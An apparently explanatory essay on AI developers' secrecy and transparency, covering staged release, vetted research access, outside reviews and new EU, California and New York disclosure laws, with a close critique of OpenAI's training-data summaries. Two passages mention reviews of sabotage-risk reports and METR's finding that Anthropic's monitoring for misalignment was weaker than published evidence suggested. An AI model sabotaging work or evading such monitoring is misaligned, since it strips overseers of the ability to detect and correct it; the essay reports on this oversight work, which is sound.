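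Training recipes help companies and governments that have chips but lack knowledge. They don't help an ordinary criminal, who couldn't afford to use them. The safety argument for secrecy is therefore an argument about the race to develop AI. This argument is hardest to apply to methods that make models both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trained models to refuse dangerous requests and also helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Bostrom's distinction between sharing safety measures and sharing science doesn't work for such methods.

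A list of data sources wouldn't help someone make a weapon, although publishing the text itself could expose private information or dangerous material that the developer had filtered out. Publishing some facts about training data even helps with safety. Wallace and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, with no clear effect on the model's performance in biology. Other developers can learn from this that a modest reduction may not protect anyone.

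The safety argument for secrecy is weakest for training compute. A competitor might learn something about a developer's efficiency from the total, but nobody could use it to carry out an attack. Even when a developer withholds the total, competitors can get a rough idea from estimates such as Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, while the public and regulators lack a reliable figure.

Risk findings can contain instructions for causing harm, and developers are right to withhold those instructions. Wallace and colleagues, for example, published their scores, reasoning and a general description of their method, but kept the modified models and the details private. Safety doesn't justify withholding the conclusion as well, because people can't prepare for a dangerous model without knowing it is dangerous.

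### Between secrecy and full release

Developers can give outsiders some of the benefits of openness without the main risk. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should not release some very capable models, at least at first, and should look for other ways to provide the benefits.

A staged release, as OpenAI tried with GPT-2, lets a developer watch for harm at each step and can give defenders a head start. But if the last step is releasing the weights, it can't be undone. Staging also stops working once another developer releases an equivalent model, which at the current lag takes a few months. The US government's CAISI, which tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so defenders still have an advantage to use.

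A developer can also let approved researchers fine-tune a model or examine its internals on the company's own servers. They can then do safety research and check published results without receiving a copy of the model. But the value of this arrangement depends on how well researchers are selected. OpenAI admitted very few of the tens of thousands who applied to study GPT-3, and researchers who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to criticise it. Vetted access also doesn't help businesses that want to keep their data private, or satisfy people who object to a few companies controlling the technology.

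Outside reviewers can read material that a company won't publish and report their assessment of it. METR did this for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), comparing drafts with and without the deletions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, nothing the companies had removed was important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how much the deletions matter without seeing them. Reviews can also improve the public version of a report. After examining an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble a revised draft.

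In October 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's latest risk report on "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but examples missing from the public version led it to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review corrected the overly favourable impression given by the published report, but readers still can't see the examples, and Anthropic decided what METR could see.

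Developers could use the same method for many questions besides catastrophic risk. A reviewer could confirm a model's training compute, or search its training data for pirated books, and publish only the result. In 2023, OpenAI promised to share GPT-4's technical details with third parties, which could have led to reviews like these.

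## What must developers now disclose by law?

Until 2025, neither European nor American law generally required developers to tell the public how they had trained a language model. The European Union and California have since introduced such duties, and New York's law on safety disclosures is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Law | In force | Who must comply | What they must publish | What only authorities receive | Maximum fine |
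|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | A summary of the training content | Technical documentation, on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | A summary of the training data | Nothing more | None in the act itself |
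| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework | Incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

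### What regulators can see in Europe

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to prepare different information for regulators, companies that build on their models, and the public.

Regulators can request the most information. Annex XI of the EU AI Act, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, covers the model's architecture, number of weights and training method, how the developer obtained and selected its data, and the training compute, training time and energy used. OpenAI left nearly all of this out of its GPT-4 report. But developers only have to hand over this information when asked, and officials must keep it confidential.

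Developers must give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. Under Annex XII, this includes the architecture and the number of weights. In principle, a start-up using OpenAI's API could learn more about a model's size than the system card discloses. However, Article 53 also protects trade secrets, which gives developers grounds to withhold details or insist on confidentiality.

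Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Most of that information, too, goes to officials.

Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each model with systemic risk. They must publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

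The AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of companies as more than 30. The August date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU.

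The EU also amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment postponed duties for "high-risk" systems. It left Article 53 unchanged.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra's data

Developers must publish the summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in, where they choose one of three size ranges for each kind of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range is so wide that GPT-3 and Olmo 3 would both fall into it.

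Developers must also name their largest public datasets and list the top 10% of the domain names from which they collected material, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer. Developers don't have to identify individual works, name the publishers that licensed material to them, or disclose what proportion of their data came from each source. The Commission left these out to protect trade secrets.

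OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows this form, runs to seven pages, whereas the model's system card describes the training data in one sentence. OpenAI reports over 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. GPT-3's five sources held about 500 billion tokens in total, so GPT-6 Astra's text collection is at least 20 times as large.

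OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and its own web crawler, GPTBot. It discloses that it may have used people's conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their privacy settings, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the data. Website owners can block GPTBot, and ChatGPT users can opt out of training.

Other answers are much less useful. OpenAI lists no domain names and describes the main websites only by type, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", so a newspaper can't tell whether OpenAI used its articles. The Commission may have made it easier to answer this way by describing the list in one passage as a "summarised narrative". But the form itself calls for actual names, gives "example.com" as a sample entry and suggests a downloadable file.

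The form also has a yes-or-no question about whether the developer paid to license material from copyright owners. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and wrote that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to content that isn't public.

Some of the dates are odd too. The form requires the latest date on which the developer collected data. OpenAI wrote that it had collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, which would be true even if it had collected more afterwards. OpenAI also gave the crawling period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, though it was founded in December 2015. It presumably used pages that someone else had collected, but it names no crawler except GPTBot. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is otherwise almost identical, but its crawling period begins in about 2018.

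The threat of fines seems to have affected when OpenAI published its summaries. Developers must post a summary by the day they launch a model in the EU. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 there on 23 April 2026, but the first version of that model's summary is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. OpenAI completed the summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before launch.

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grade these summaries. By early December 2026, their *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The best grades went to small open developers such as the French company Pleias, and to Apertus.

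In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls. This is its most serious finding and is easy to check, though its grades depend on the lab's own reading of the law. If the AI Office accepts this omission, the most informative part of the form will have no effect.

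The lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary, because one summary can cover several models if the content would be the same. OpenAI wrote that its figures for GPT-6 Astra apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which may be why it doesn't seem to have published a separate summary for GPT-6.2 Astra. That can't explain why gpt-oss is also on the list, and the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover these summaries.

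### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems, free or paid, released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data that addresses 12 subjects, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists exemptions for systems used for security, aircraft operation and national defence. The act sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair business practices.

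OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in five paragraphs. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, material from users and trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the total size as "trillions of tokens". It names no dataset, so readers can't tell how the data for one model differed from the data for another. OpenAI writes that it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, a year after it published GPT-3. Perhaps it was counting only the systems that the law covers.

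The same company therefore published much less under California's law than under the EU's. The law firm Goodwin (2026) described Anthropic's statement as more structured than OpenAI's. It expected other developers to model theirs on these two, but any that copy OpenAI's will reveal very little.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such rules to nutrition labels and argue that the rules often fall short of their aims because policymakers have paid too little attention to research on effective disclosure. A food label gives the grams of sugar in a particular product, so shoppers can compare it with another. OpenAI's statement is more like a label that says only that a company's products contain sugar, fat and other ingredients, which would be accurate but nearly useless.

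Even so, xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that its choice of datasets is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that forcing the company to reveal it takes its property and compels its speech.

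In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). As the law firm Jones Walker pointed out, the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". Supporters of the law filed their briefs in July. The appeals court doesn't seem to have ruled by early December 2026, so the law remains in force.

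xAI's conduct in Europe makes its objection less convincing. In July 2026 it published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, which Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, examined. xAI put the model in the largest size range for text, images, audio and video, and reported using all six types of source on the form. It could reply that the Commission designed the form to protect trade secrets, while California's law has no such exception. But OpenAI's five paragraphs suggest that a company can respond to the California law without giving away anything a competitor could use. Whether a response that vague is enough is a question no court has settled.

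### Safety reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires disclosures about risk rather than training data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. In a legislative analysis, the California State Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and control their own use of their models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, intended uses, risk assessments and outside evaluations. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The state's emergency office privately receives summaries of risks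 from models that companies use internally.

OpenAI was already publishing a Preparedness Framework and system cards, so SB 53 mainly limits its freedom to stop publishing these documents and adds little to what the public sees. The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A delay like Google's in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro could now lead to a fine if the model were large enough for SB 53 to apply.

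Outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds the legal thresholds for training compute, because developers don't publish how much they used. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, but below California's threshold of 10^26.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. A new office within New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

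Congress has not passed a comparable law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order didn't itself repeal any state law. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department and impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

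### Have these laws restored what OpenAI stopped publishing?

None of these laws requires a developer to release weights. They have restored much of the missing information about how OpenAI builds its models for European regulators, but very little for the public:

| Item | In the GPT-3 paper | What the public must now receive | What EU regulators can request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
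| Data sources | Five, with the share of each | Large public datasets, top domain names and general descriptions | How the developer obtained and selected the data |
| Amount of training text | 300 billion tokens | One of three ranges | The number of data points |
| Training compute | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| Training method | In detail | Nothing | Yes |

Regulators can check whether a company's compute puts it under stricter rules, and they can demand corrections. But they can't publish what they learn, so outside scientists still can't test the developer's claims or build on its methods.

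The public gains most from the EU's training summaries. The summary for GPT-6 Astra discloses a few facts that outsiders never had about GPT-4, such as the name of a large dataset and the models that generated synthetic data. If the AI Office enforced the requirement to name websites, the summaries would in one respect disclose more than the GPT-3 paper did, since OpenAI never listed the sites in GPT-3's filtered web data.

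Developers also don't have to publish the EU summary or California's report for models they don't release. The summary is due when a developer puts a model on the market, and the report is due when it deploys one. OpenAI could therefore post 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model without publishing either document about that model.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish the training data summaries the EU requires for models they launched before August 2025. If OpenAI still offers GPT-4 in Europe then, it will have to describe the model's training data, more than four years after declining to do so. It can leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but it must identify and explain them.
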